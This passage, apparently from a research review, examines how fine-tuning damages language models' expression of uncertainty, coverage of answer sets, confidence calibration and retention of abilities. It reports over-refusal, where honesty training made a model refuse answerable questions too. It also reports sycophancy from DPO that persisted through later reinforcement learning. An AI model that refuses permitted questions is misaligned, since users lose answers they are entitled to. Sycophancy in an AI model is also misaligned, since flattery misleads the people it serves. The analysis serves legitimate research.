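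Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, studied whether a model declines unanswerable questions while still answering the others. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, it invented answers more often, but it recovered sharply after about 60 updates of honesty training. Linear probes fitted to the original model could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions in the fine-tuned one. Shi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had damaged how the model expresses what it knows rather than the knowledge itself.

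The probes are stronger evidence for this than the recovery is. On one test, honesty training raised the F1 score from 56.5 to 68.6, but the model refused more answerable questions as well as more unanswerable ones, and the gap between the two refusal rates narrowed from 23.3 to 20.9 percentage points. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses every question gets an F1 score of 66.7. Another recovery method scored almost exactly that on three tests, with gaps of only 1 to 7 points. Shi and colleagues' own method, which resets a small set of neurons to their earlier values, widened the gap on most of the tests.

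*Continual Calibration* (2026) more directly compares a property of sets, coverage, with a property of single answers, accuracy. Coverage is how often a list of possible answers includes the right one. The list contains every answer whose probability exceeds a threshold, which an analyst sets using test examples so that coverage is 90%. After a 1.4-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews, its average coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.67. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, coverage fell from 0.87 to 0.34, while accuracy changed by only two points. Across the classification experiments, coverage fell about 3.4 times as far as accuracy on average.

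Later training can lower coverage without lowering accuracy, so a loss of coverage doesn't show that later training destroys relational properties faster in general. Suppose the list includes only answers with a probability of at least 0.5, and the right answer's probability drops from 0.6 to 0.4, with its nearest rival at 0.3. The right answer is still the model's top answer, but it is no longer on the list. In one set of experiments with Llama 3 8B, choosing new thresholds from 1,000 fresh examples per task reduced the loss of coverage to 1.1 points. Most of the loss there came from using an old threshold that no longer suited the model, and the model had not been trained to keep matching it.

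Fine-tuning can also make stated confidence less accurate. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measured the squared error of models' stated confidence on questions about common misconceptions. In one setting, standard fine-tuning raised the error by 14.7 points, while a method that adapts the learning rate to the loss limited the rise to 9.1. This error also rises when a model gets more answers wrong, so some of the increase may not be a loss of calibration. Results also depend on when confidence is measured. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that a measure of how well confidence ranks answers could drop by as much as 0.29 between one pass over the training data and the next.

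Adding general data to the later training does not reliably prevent forgetting. In *CapTrack* (2026), post-training on a broad set of instructions preserved some abilities better than post-training on legal texts did, and others worse. The source of the responses may matter more than their subject. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) and Shenfeld and colleagues both report that models forget less when they train on their own current responses. If that holds for relations, later reinforcement learning should harm a trained invariance less than later supervised fine-tuning would. It should also leave bad habits in place, and in Blank and colleagues' experiment, the sycophancy that OLMo 3 acquired from DPO did survive later reinforcement learning.
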